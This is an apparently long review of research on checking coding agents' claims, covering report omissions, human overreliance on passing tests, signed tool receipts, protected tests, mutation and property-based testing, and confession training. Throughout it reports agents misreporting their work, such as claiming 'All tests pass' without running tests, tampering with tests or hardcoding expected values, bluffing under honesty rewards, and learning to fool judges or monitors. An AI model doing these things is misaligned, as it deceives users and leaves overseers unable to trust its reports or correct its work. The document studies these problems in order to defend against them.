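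They then gave each message to a language model, standing in for a human reader, and asked it to list the kinds of action the message implied, such as reading a file or running a command. They scored each list against the log with F1, which falls when the list contains wrong actions or omits real ones. The average score was 0.20 out of 1, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log.

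Both figures mostly reflect how short the messages are. The median session had 59 actions, and the median message made four claims. Each claim could match only one action, so four claims could cover at most 7% of a 59-action log. Even a correct list of four actions would score only 0.13 against that log. Most users don't need to know about every file the agent opened, so a low score doesn't show that a message left out anything important.

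A short message isn't much of a warning sign either. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, messages omitted only 1.6 percentage points more of the log than in other sessions.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims the log didn't support, but the measure proved unreliable when they checked it. A language model had judged many of the claims, and they judged 99 of these by hand without first seeing the model's verdicts. The model found support for 67% of the 99 claims, while they found it for only 36%. Agreement was little better than chance (Cohen's κ of 0.185, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They therefore draw no conclusion from the overall figure of 35.3% unsupported claims.

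One claim checked by hand was "All tests pass." The agent had run several commands, but they only searched the text of the test files and did not run any tests.

### Asking questions about the work

A better way to judge a report is to ask whether a reader can answer questions about the work. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* with 37 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The agent investigated the issue, wrote a fix, tested it and assessed the remaining risks. After each of these four stages, a language model picked out facts from the full record, such as a failed attempt or an unresolved risk, and turned a sample of them into questions with reference answers. A model then tried to answer the same 4,799 questions from different sets of material.

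| What the model could read | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| The user's instructions and the agent's reports | 52.0% |
| Everything displayed in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record | 92.7% |

The agents themselves got 93.6% right when asked directly, so a user could learn most of these facts by asking, but would have to suspect a problem first. In one Django task, the agent had noticed that after a password change, some users could get a server error on their next visit from another device, instead of just being logged out. The model that read the full record could say what triggered the error, but the one that read the reports could not.

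Even in the 30 tasks where the final fix passed the hidden tests, the reports supported 34.8 percentage points fewer correct answers than the full record.

The reports often mentioned the relevant event but gave too little detail. Two people examined a sample of the facts that the model couldn't recover from the reports, and their judgments imply that such cases made up 55% or 59% of the lost information. One report mentioned a test with a fake version of a database program but didn't explain that there were two test scripts, or what each was for.

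When Xu and colleagues added another bare mention of a missing fact to a report, the model's answers didn't improve. Adding an extract from the record raised the model's score by 18.9 points compared with the bare mention. The researchers could see the answers when they chose the extracts, and some extracts repeated much of the answer's wording. Without those extracts, the gain was 13.8 points.

Xu and colleagues also examined whether missing facts would affect what a supervisor does next. They had a model play the supervisor and write the agent's next instruction. Restoring a missing fact changed the instruction 72% of the time, compared with 53% when they repeated a fact that the supervisor could already find in the reports. (The difference was 18.9 points after they paired the cases by task, which happens to match the figure for the extracts.)

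However, the changed instructions seldom dealt with the restored fact. Only one of the seven that the researchers inspected for this explicitly targeted it. When agents continued from 14 pairs of instructions, the better-informed instruction led to better behaviour in four pairs and worse in none. This is encouraging, but 14 pairs are too few to be conclusive, and no human supervisor took part.

### Hidden defects and passing checks

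In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an obvious defect that made the supplied checks fail, and in two it had a hidden defect that the checks missed. Participants couldn't see what the checks tested, but the instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

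They fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had a result. The table shows what happened to all 71.

| What the participant did | Hidden defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but not for any particular problem | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem that wasn't the actual one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
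| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect after a relevant test or question | 26 |
| Fixed the defect in another way | 2 |

Most participants who missed a defect had made some effort to look for one. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero. The participant had to think of that case, just as the user of `days_in_month` has to think of the year 2100.

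Participants left a hidden defect in the code in 43 cases, and in 34 of these (79%) they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident in the 43 cases as when they had fixed the defect. Time spent was a better indicator of whether they had caught a defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the defects they caught and 5.8 on those they missed. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no apparent difference.

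One participant described running the tests and the required checks, and said, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct." This is a clear case of overreliance on passing checks. But the experiment doesn't show how much passing checks contributed to the misplaced confidence, because every hidden defect came with them. A group that saw the same code without checks might have been just as confident. Wrong solutions were also unusually common in these tasks. Half of the solutions that passed at first were wrong, whereas the stronger tests in *SWE-ABS* suggested that about a fifth of a leading agent's passing patches were. Confidence that people had learned from ordinary work would therefore have been too high here.

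Seeing a failure seemed to make people more careful, though perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task with failing checks, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

Some professional developers also treat passing tests as a guarantee that code is correct. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) report this in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, based on interviews with 17 experienced developers in mid-2025. The researchers see it as one of several shortcuts the developers used to cope with large amounts of code they hadn't written and found slow to understand. Others were stricter, and one approved every line individually, at least for serious work. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers,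 so the interviews can't show how common either habit is.

### Earlier experiments with running code and proposed tests

Before agents took over whole tasks, researchers tried to help programmers judge short pieces of AI-written code. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023), eight people used an editor that shows a running program's values beside each line. Another nine had to run the code themselves and print any values they wanted to see.

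Each person judged five AI suggestions for each of two tasks. All six failures occurred in the group without the live display, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.206). In three of the failures, the person ran out of time before deciding.

In the other three, the person accepted wrong code for finding the most common pair of letters in a string. The task required the program to settle ties alphabetically, but the code didn't. One of the three never ran the code, and the other two ran a single suggestion on the supplied example without noticing the tie. One of them had relied on a comment in the code that described it as handling ties alphabetically.

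Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, had people judge tests before they judged code. Their system, TiCoder, proposes a test and asks whether it matches what the user wants. It then discards any suggested code that conflicts with the answer. Fifteen programmers each did three tasks, one under each of these conditions:

| What the programmer did first | Correct judgments of the code | Reported mental load (0–100) |
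|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and went straight to five suggestions | 40% | 45 |
| Decided whether two proposed tests should pass | 84% | 28 |
| Supplied the expected output for two tests | 64% | 30 |

The improvement from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the improvement to 64% was not. Part of the benefit came from having fewer suggestions left to examine, so people may not have become that much better at reading code.

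One task asked for the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0, so the answer for the list 1, 2, 4, 6 is 0. Everyone who saw a test with 0 as the expected output correctly approved it, but half of those who had to supply the output wrote 3. Recognising the right answer was easier than producing it, though Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have approved a test that wrongly expected 3. Still, TiCoder's users had to decide whether a specific input and output were what they wanted, which nobody can do with a count of 256 passing tests.

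None of these experiments involved robots, so it is uncertain how far they apply to someone watching a simulated arm put a mug on a shelf. Like the people with the live display, that person sees behaviour rather than code. But the live display showed values from the actual program, while the simulated arm moves according to estimates of weight and friction. A viewer might notice the arm passing too close to the kettle, but couldn't tell if the mug stays in the gripper only because the friction estimate is too high. A convincing video could therefore produce the same misplaced confidence as a passing test.

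### Short summaries and full logs

A full log lets the user check a claim, but few people read one. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched an agent's actions as it worked, and those who did mostly glanced at them. *I'm Not Reading All of That* (Catalan and colleagues, 2026), a study of four software engineers, found that their mental engagement fell as the agent's task went on. Quick inspection may not be enough, either. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) notes that among earlier studies of people who program as part of other work, some found that looking over the data caught errors, while others found that it made people overconfident in wrong results.

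*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 people. The agent's tasks involved finding information or filling a shopping cart rather than testing code, but participants had the same problem of judging finished work from a record of steps.

In the opening study, people had screenshots and the agent's full account of its steps. Many found the account long and repetitive, and they missed small errors that mattered. Ten of 12 completed attempts to work out the savings from an aquarium pass were wrong, often because the agent had guessed a child's ticket price. Reading the account didn't always help. One participant believed the agent's own description of adding three items to a cart, but the cart contained only two.

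The researchers then tried shorter displays. With a flowchart of the agent's main steps, people recognised only 39% of the wrong answers as wrong or unproven. With a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they recognised 65% but took longer. Each display came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake easy because a sensible step looks the same whether the agent carried it out well or badly.

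Summaries could also be better without being longer. Xu and colleagues had a model use the full record to rewrite agents' reports at about the same total length. In the cases they compared, the share of questions that a reader could answer fully rose from 67% to 75%. So some omissions come from poor selection rather than lack of space.

### Claims linked to their records

A layered report is meant to combine both approaches. The user reads a short claim and can follow a link to the part of the record that supports it, as with Codex's early citations of terminal output. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested such a display in their last study. It listed each task's requirements, marked each one with a green check mark, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked it to the relevant text and screenshots. Each participant judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary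 record, and half of the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Ordinary record | Layered display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people correctly rejected an answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy amounts to two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the layered display didn't help them catch more errors. The two extra correct judgments came from right answers that people had rejected with the ordinary record. People also became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, but the size of this effect is very uncertain because there were so few participants.

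The check marks may explain some of that confidence. The researchers prepared the display by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green mark even if the agent had wrongly recorded it as met. The links led to real screenshots, but a reader who trusted the mark had little reason to open them. Participants liked being able to move between a claim and its evidence, and everyone used the text record at some point, compared with half the people in the study of shorter displays. Layering therefore seems to make checking faster and more likely, but these results give no reason to expect it to make people better at spotting errors.

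A program can instead build the links from the code or the log, without relying on the agent's account. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe such a system and test it partly on code that researchers changed to contradict its documentation but still pass the existing tests. In most settings, the linked views helped eight language models find important decisions and the evidence for them. The readers were all models, so it is still unclear whether people would benefit too.

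In the billing example, a link to the terminal output would let the user find the 14 skipped tests, and a link to the full trajectory would show that the agent edited the code after the run. Neither link would show that all six refund tests used small refunds and none refunded a whole charge. To find that gap, the user would have to open the tests and think about which refunds customers might ask for.

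## What makes test and simulator evidence more trustworthy?

Links help a reader check a report, but it also makes sense to improve the evidence before anyone reads it. The check should have run on the finished work, the agent should have passed it honestly, and the pass should show that the work does what the user asked for. These requirements need different remedies, and a remedy for one often does nothing for the others.

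### A record the agent can't write

When a language model requests a command, the software around it, called the runtime, runs the command and returns the output. The runtime can therefore keep its own record of what ran, whatever the agent later writes in its report.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a runtime that issues a signed receipt for each command. The receipt gives the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the input and output. A hash is a short string computed from data, and it changes if the data changes. The runtime signs each receipt with a secret key that the model never receives, so an agent that invents a test run has no valid receipt to cite. Receipts in *Epistemic Guard* (2026) also record whether the command ran and whether it succeeded, and its software has no function for signing text that the model wrote.

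Neither receipt has a field for the version of the code. If an agent passes the tests and then edits the function without rerunning them, its receipt is genuine but applies to the old version. The receipt should also include the commit identifier, which the version-control program Git assigns to each saved state of a project. Anyone can then check whether the tests ran on the version they are about to accept.

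The open-source project in-toto publishes a standard format for test results, with fields for the overall result, the configuration, a link, and lists of the tests that passed, gave warnings or failed. It has no list for skipped tests, so the 14 skipped tests in the refund example would be missing.

A signature is worthless if the agent can reach the signing key, and a coding agent can run almost any command in its workspace, so it could use a key stored there to sign anything. OWASP's *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, slides from the software security organisation, suggests asking whether an attacker who had taken over the whole job could still produce a trusted record. Under SLSA, a framework for grading how securely software is built, a signed record from an ordinary hosted service counts as only "weak tamper protection", and strong protection requires a hardened service.

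Leading agents seem to invent test runs only rarely, so receipts alone would catch few false claims. Including the tested commit in each receipt should help more, because it would also catch an agent reporting a real pass for the wrong version of the code.

### Rerunning from a clean copy

A test can pass on one computer because of a file or program that other computers lack. To rule this out, a separate service can download the saved code, install only what the project lists as necessary, and run the tests again. Many projects do this automatically after every change, a practice called continuous integration (CI).

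Vangala and Malik (2026), in *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, had Claude Code, Codex and Gemini each build 50 projects in four languages, then ran the projects in a clean environment. The share that ran on the first attempt ranged from 18% for Claude Code in Java to 96% for Claude Code in JavaScript. After up to ten rounds of repair, every combination of agent and language reached at least 94%. In 28 of Claude Code's 32 initial failures in C++, the project relied on a system library that the clean environment lacked. Those projects might have run on a developer's own machine.

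An earlier study, *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues, 2025), found that 68.3% of 300 projects ran as delivered, although the instructions asked for full reproducibility. Many of the failures came from ordinary coding errors that would have stopped the project on any computer, so neither study measures how often code that passes on the agent's computer fails elsewhere.

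A robot can do something similar by taking a new camera image and repeating the simulation just before it moves. If somebody has moved the kettle in the meantime, the new run may show the collision.

### Protected tests and a list of changes

A tampered test suite will also pass in a clean copy, so the service that reruns the tests should take the test files from a source the agent couldn't edit. Read-only tests reduced cheating in *ImpossibleBench*, as did Thaman's hardened environment.

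Strictly protecting the tests causes trouble when a test is wrong. If the project's tests expect 29 days in February 2100, a correct function will fail. The service can run both the original tests and the agent's version, and show the user every difference. Here, the user would see one failure with the original tests and one expected value that the agent had changed from 29 to 28. The differences shown should also include deleted tests, skipped tests, and changes to the test program's settings.

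A list of changed tests won't reveal special-casing, because the agent doesn't change the tests. *EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that refuses to run a command or edit a file until the agent has stated its reason, and keeps the reasons in a journal outside the agent's workspace. For shell commands, the system also compares the declared type of action with the actual effect, and raises an alarm if a command declared "read-only" changes a file.

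They tested the system with two open-weight models on contest problems from *ImpossibleBench*, whose tests no program can pass without cheating. The models cheated in 49 of 400 runs, tampering with the tests in 16 and fitting the code to a faulty test in 33. The stated reasons disclosed the cheating in 44 of those 49 runs. One agent wrote that it was adding a "hardcoded lookup table of expected values to pass the unit tests".

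The automatic comparison caught only three runs, all of which the agents had already disclosed in their reasons. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from the agents' candour, which the experiment didn't penalise, and people had to read the reasons to find the admissions. In three of the five missed runs, the agent had edited a test, so a list of changed test files would have raised the total to 47.

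### Tests that must fail first

A new test may pass because it checks almost nothing. One way to find out is to run it on the code from before the fix, where it should fail, and then on the fixed code, where it should pass. Suppose an agent has added the century rule to `days_in_month` and is considering three tests:

| Test for February 2100 | Old function | Fixed function | Keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
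| Result is not `None` | Passes | Passes | No |
| Result is 29 | Passes | Fails | No |
| Result is 28 | Fails | Passes | Yes |

*REAgent* judged tests in a similar way, using human developers' fixes. An agent at work usually has only its own fix to compare with, and the fix and the test may contain the same mistake. Suppose the agent believes that no year ending in 00 is a leap year. It changes the function to match and adds a test that expects 28 days in February 2000. The test fails on the old function, which correctly returned 29, and passes on the new one, so it meets the requirement even though both the test and the fix are wrong.

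The method also provides little information about new features. If `days_in_month` didn't exist before, every test of it fails on the old code, even one that only checks that the result `is not None`. Someone has to check that the test failed for the expected reason.

### Tests from an agent that didn't write the code

Held-out tests address the third link, between passing tests and doing what the user asked for, but most users have nobody to write them. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, gave the job to a second agent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services, one for documents and payments, one for room bookings and one for equipment loans, and wrote its own tests. Another instance of the same model, which couldn't see the builder's conversation or tests, wrote tests from the specification alone, then read the code and added more.

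The researchers ran both sets of tests on versions of the services with 46 planted faults. Averaged over five runs, the builder's tests caught 85.1% and the second agent's caught 95.4%. The builder's payment code, for example, correctly recognised a repeated request even if the user had logged in again, but its tests never checked this. The builder's tests missed two faults of this general kind in all ten chances to catch them, while the second agent's tests caught them in six of the ten.

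Tests from GPT-5.5 in the same role caught 85.1%, no more than the builder's own. This is only one pair of models, so it doesn't show that a different company's model never helps. The experiment shows that an independent agent can write tests that catch more faults, but not that it would have saved these users from a bug, because the builder's finished programs were all correct.

The extra tests also raised false alarms. If one failed test had been enough to block a release, they would have blocked correct programs in 14 of 15 runs. Most of these blocks came from a defect in the researchers' test program, which counted tests it couldn't run as failures. With the defect fixed, the tests would still have blocked correct programs in eight of 15 runs, although fewer than 1% of the second agent's tests were wrong. A small error rate is enough to cause this in a large suite. If each test independently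 has a 1% chance of being wrong, a suite of 70 tests has about a 50% chance of containing at least one wrong test.

Sion and April therefore let the builder dispute a failure. They showed the builder the input and the wrong behaviour but never the test's code, and allowed three rounds. Each failure still gives the builder some information, so after enough rounds a held-out suite becomes more like a visible one.

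For a robot, a real-world trial is the closest equivalent to a held-out test. Researchers can also use a few dozen of these trials to correct a simulator's average error, as SureSim does.

### Planting small faults

Mutation testing measures how well a test suite detects mistakes in code. A program makes many copies of the code, called mutants, each with one small fault, and runs the suite on every copy. *Test vs Mutant* (2026) defines the mutation score as the share of mutants that make a test fail.

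The table shows six mutants of the original `days_in_month`, which lacks the century rule. The original test suite is unchanged and checks for 28 days in February 2023, 29 in February 2024 and 30 in April 2024.

| Change to the code | Caught by the three tests? | Extra test that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| `return 29` becomes `return 30` | Yes | |
| `return 28` becomes `return 27` | Yes | |
| `return 30` becomes `return 31` | Yes | |
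| `return 31` becomes `return 30` | No | January 2024 has 31 days |
| `year % 4` becomes `year % 2` | No | February 2022 has 28 days |
| November drops out of the list of 30-day months | No | November 2024 has 30 days |

The mutation score is 3/6, or 50%. The three extra tests raise it to 100%, and the unmutated function passes all six tests, but it still wrongly returns 29 for February 2100. Mutation testing changes existing code, so it gives little help when the fault is a missing rule.

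Some mutants behave exactly like the original code. For whole numbers, `year % 4 < 1` means the same as `year % 4 == 0`, so no test can catch that change. Testers should leave such mutants out of the score. However, *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) notes that no program can identify them in every case.

Tools that add tests in this way can also preserve a bug. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) discards any generated test that fails on the original code, on the assumption that the code is correct. With the faulty `days_in_month`, that rule would discard the test that expects 28 days in February 2100.

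Tests can score high and still have important gaps, even when the code is right. In Sion and April's study, the builder's tests caught a median of 95.2% of simple mutants but an average of only 85.1% of the planted faults, some of which involved subtle interactions.

### Stating a rule instead of examples

In property-based testing, the tester states a rule that should always hold, and a program generates many inputs to look for an exception. For example, the rule that any 400 consecutive years have 146,097 days gives this test in Hypothesis, a Python library:

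```python
@given(st.integers(min_value=1, max_value=9000))
def test_cycle(start):
    total = sum(days_in_month(year, month)
                for year in range(start, start + 400)
                for month in range(1, 13))
    assert total == 146097
```

The faulty function fails the 400-year test for every starting year, so the first input exposes it. Another test could compare each month's length with Python's own calendar, but 100 months drawn uniformly at random from the years 1 to 9999 would have only about a 6% chance of including a bad one. However, a function that swapped the lengths of April and May would pass the 400-year test, while the calendar comparison would catch it with almost any random sample of months.

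Agents can derive rules from a program's documentation. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) describes instructions that have Claude Code do this, write the tests, and decide whether each failure is a real bug or a mistake in the test. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026) applied the approach to ten programs, including compilers and databases, and found 65 new bugs that maintainers confirmed. Most of the bugs it reported produced wrong results, which a search for crashes would have missed.

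Such a search still finds bugs that testing against documented rules misses. The tool MetaMut found 23 compiler crashes and the agent found four, with none in common. Some documented rules were also hard to test because the program's output doesn't show whether it followed them.

### Proof

A formal proof can cover every input. Someone states a property in a precise logical language, and a program checks each step of an argument that the code has that property. The proof guarantees only the stated property. One could validly prove that the faulty `days_in_month` always returns 28, 29, 30 or 31, but the function would still return the wrong number for February 2100. To exclude that error, the property has to include the century rule, so its author has to know the rule.

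A short argument can show that the corrected function is always right. The code uses the year only to check whether it is divisible by 4, 100 or 400, so its results repeat every 400 years, as the calendar does. If all 4,800 months of one cycle match a trusted calendar, every other cycle must match too, though most programs have more cases to check than this.

A proof about a robot's plan has the same limit, since it can't cover a wet handle that the model lists as dry.

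### Is it enough to ask for these methods?

An informal comparison from September 2026 examined the effect of a user just naming a testing method. Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote a program for the compression format Zstandard under 30 sets of instructions. Some named a method, such as property-based testing, or a particular proof tool, and one gave no advice about testing. Each set had 80 runs at each of two effort levels, and the comparison measured the share of runs that passed every hidden test.

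No set of instructions did much better than the others, and agents with no advice did better than average. The agents' work suggests that this is because most of them wrote their usual unit tests and used the method they were told to use only superficially. Agents told to use mutation testing rarely did so properly, and one agent's formal proof assumed the statements it was supposed to prove. Another agent recognised that it might read a sequence of bits in the wrong order and wrote a test for this, but its test sequence was the same forwards and backwards, so code that read the bits in reverse passed.

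The ranking deserves little weight. With 80 runs, the margin of error on a pass rate can reach 11 percentage points, and a few of the 30 sets of instructions will finish near the top by luck. The comparison used one model and one task, and the write-up omits much experimental detail. Instructions that the experimenter wrote from experience of agents' usual mistakes scored highest, but the agents only partly followed them. The observations of what agents did are more informative than the scores.

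Instructions can matter more when the whole task is to write tests. *PBT-Bench* (2026) asks agents to find planted bugs in 40 Python libraries, and a test counts only if it fails on the buggy version and passes on the fixed one. Depending on the model, detailed instructions for property-based testing changed the share of bugs found by −8 to +42 percentage points. The best agent found 83% of the bugs.

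### Training agents to admit failures

Developers can also train agents to report more accurately, as OpenAI did when it taught Codex to admit that some tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a more general method. After answering, the model receives another message prompting it to write a confession, a separate report that lists what the answer should have achieved, whether it did, and any doubts. Another model scores the confession for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a test therefore gets extra reward for admitting it, without losing any of the reward for its answer.

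OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases, including those where it followed its instructions. If it broke instructions in a fifth of cases, for example, it would have left 22% of its violations unconfessed.

A follow-up, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. After training, the model admitted bad behaviour more often in most evaluations, but less often in one on deliberately poor performance. In most of those cases, it admitted giving wrong answers but not doing so on purpose. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may confess honestly to what people ask about but leave out problems nobody thought to ask about.

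Models can also confess to things they haven't done. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct confessed to four traits that nobody had trained into it, including inventing citations, in 17.5–20% of its answers to relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so in 0–2.5%. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) found that confession rates depended heavily on how the researchers asked. If an agent confesses that it skipped the tests, the user should still check the log.

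### When the check becomes the target

All training of this kind faces the objection that a model learns to satisfy whatever check determines its reward. An agent can learn to game tests, and it could also learn to evade the monitor in *The Verification Horizon*, a detector of unfaithful claims, or a confession judge.

Barak and colleagues reply that an honest confession is usually easier to produce than a convincing lie. Suppose a model attempting a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests honestly and a 50% chance by cheating, so cheating is more likely to be rewarded. To confess, however, it only has to point to the line where it cheated, which the judge can easily verify. Even if the judge would believe a lie half the time, an honest confession is more likely to be rewarded as long as the judge accepts true confessions more than half the time.

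OpenAI tested this with a judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to fool it by writing false word counts after its sentences. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but they became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

The argument is weaker when the model claims that nothing went wrong. The judge then has no admission to verify and must search the whole answer for faults, which may be as hard as judging the answer without the model's report. A model that could predict which faults the judge would miss might do best by not reporting them.

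Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when a related reward teaches a model to bluff. The model has to judge whether a program is correct. If it answers "correct", it receives a reward *b* without any check. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails, and it receives *r* only if a checker confirms the failure. On a buggy program, the bluff always earns *b*. If the model's counterexamples work with probability *p*, the honest answer earns *pr* on average, so honesty should survive when

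*pr* > *b*

For one of their models, *p* was 0.735 before this training, so the threshold for *r* was about 1.36 times *b*. No run above the threshold ended in bluffing. But a very large *r* caused the opposite error. When *pr* was three times *b*, the two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct. Both models were small, and the programs were short exercises. Still, the result shows that adding a reward for honesty isn't enough if an unchecked claim of success earns more reward.

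Developers can also keep information about the check away from the agent. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes training in which the agent can't see material used only for grading. This makes it harder for the agent to copy answers or alter tests, but the grades still shape its behavior, so it can learn to exploit whatever the tests miss. A check that plays no part in training avoids this problem, though it gradually loses that advantage if developers adjust the training whenever the agent does badly on it.

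### Two model reports

Sion and April include a sample report that gives a status for each requirement and has a section headed "NOT VERIFIED". They haven't tested whether such reports help people make better decisions. The invented report below applies the idea to the century rule in a program that calculates lease payments.

| Part | Report on the code change |
|---|---|
| Change | February now has 28 days in years ending in 00, unless 400 divides the year. I edited `dates.py`. I also changed the expected value in the February 2100 test from 29 to 28, because the test contained the old rule. |
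| What ran | The full test suite (`pytest`), and a comparison with Python's own calendar. |
| On what | Commit `4f2a91c`, in a clean copy of the project. I made no edits afterwards. |
| Result | 209 of 212 tests passed, none failed, and three were skipped because they need the payments database. The changed test fails on the old code. All 4,800 months from 2000 to 2399 match Python's calendar. CI run 318 has the output. |
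| Not tested | Lease payments, which the three skipped tests cover. I also haven't checked payment schedules that the old code has already produced. |

The CI service should fill in the command, the commit and the counts, so that the user doesn't depend on the agent for them. The comparison over a full calendar cycle supports the claim about every month far better than the 209 passing tests do. The user also learns that the next step is to run the three skipped tests with a database. The last row is the hardest to trust, because the agent can list only the gaps it has noticed.

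A robot that has planned how to move the mug could report:

| Part | Report on the simulated plan |
|---|---|
| Plan | Grip the mug by the handle, lift it, swing left and lower it onto the shelf. |
| What ran | 20 simulations of this plan, with small changes to the mug's position, weight and friction. I had rejected 11 other plans first. |
| On what | A model of the kitchen from camera images taken at 14:02. The images gave the positions and shapes. The weight and friction are estimates. |
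| Result | The mug ended upright on the shelf in 19 runs. It slipped during the swing in the run with the lowest friction. The arm never touched the kettle. |
| Real-world record | Of the last 60 similar moves that succeeded in simulation, 52 also succeeded on the real arm. |
| Not tested | This plan on the real arm, a wet handle, liquid in the mug, or anything that has moved since 14:02. |

If the earlier moves really were similar, their record of 52 successes out of 60, or 87%, is a better guide to the plan's chance of working than the 19 successes in 20 simulator runs. The 95% rate in those runs is less reliable because the robot chose the variations and they all depend on the same simulator. The one failure also suggests a simple precaution, drying the handle. The robot can then check for slipping just after lifting the mug, before the swing.
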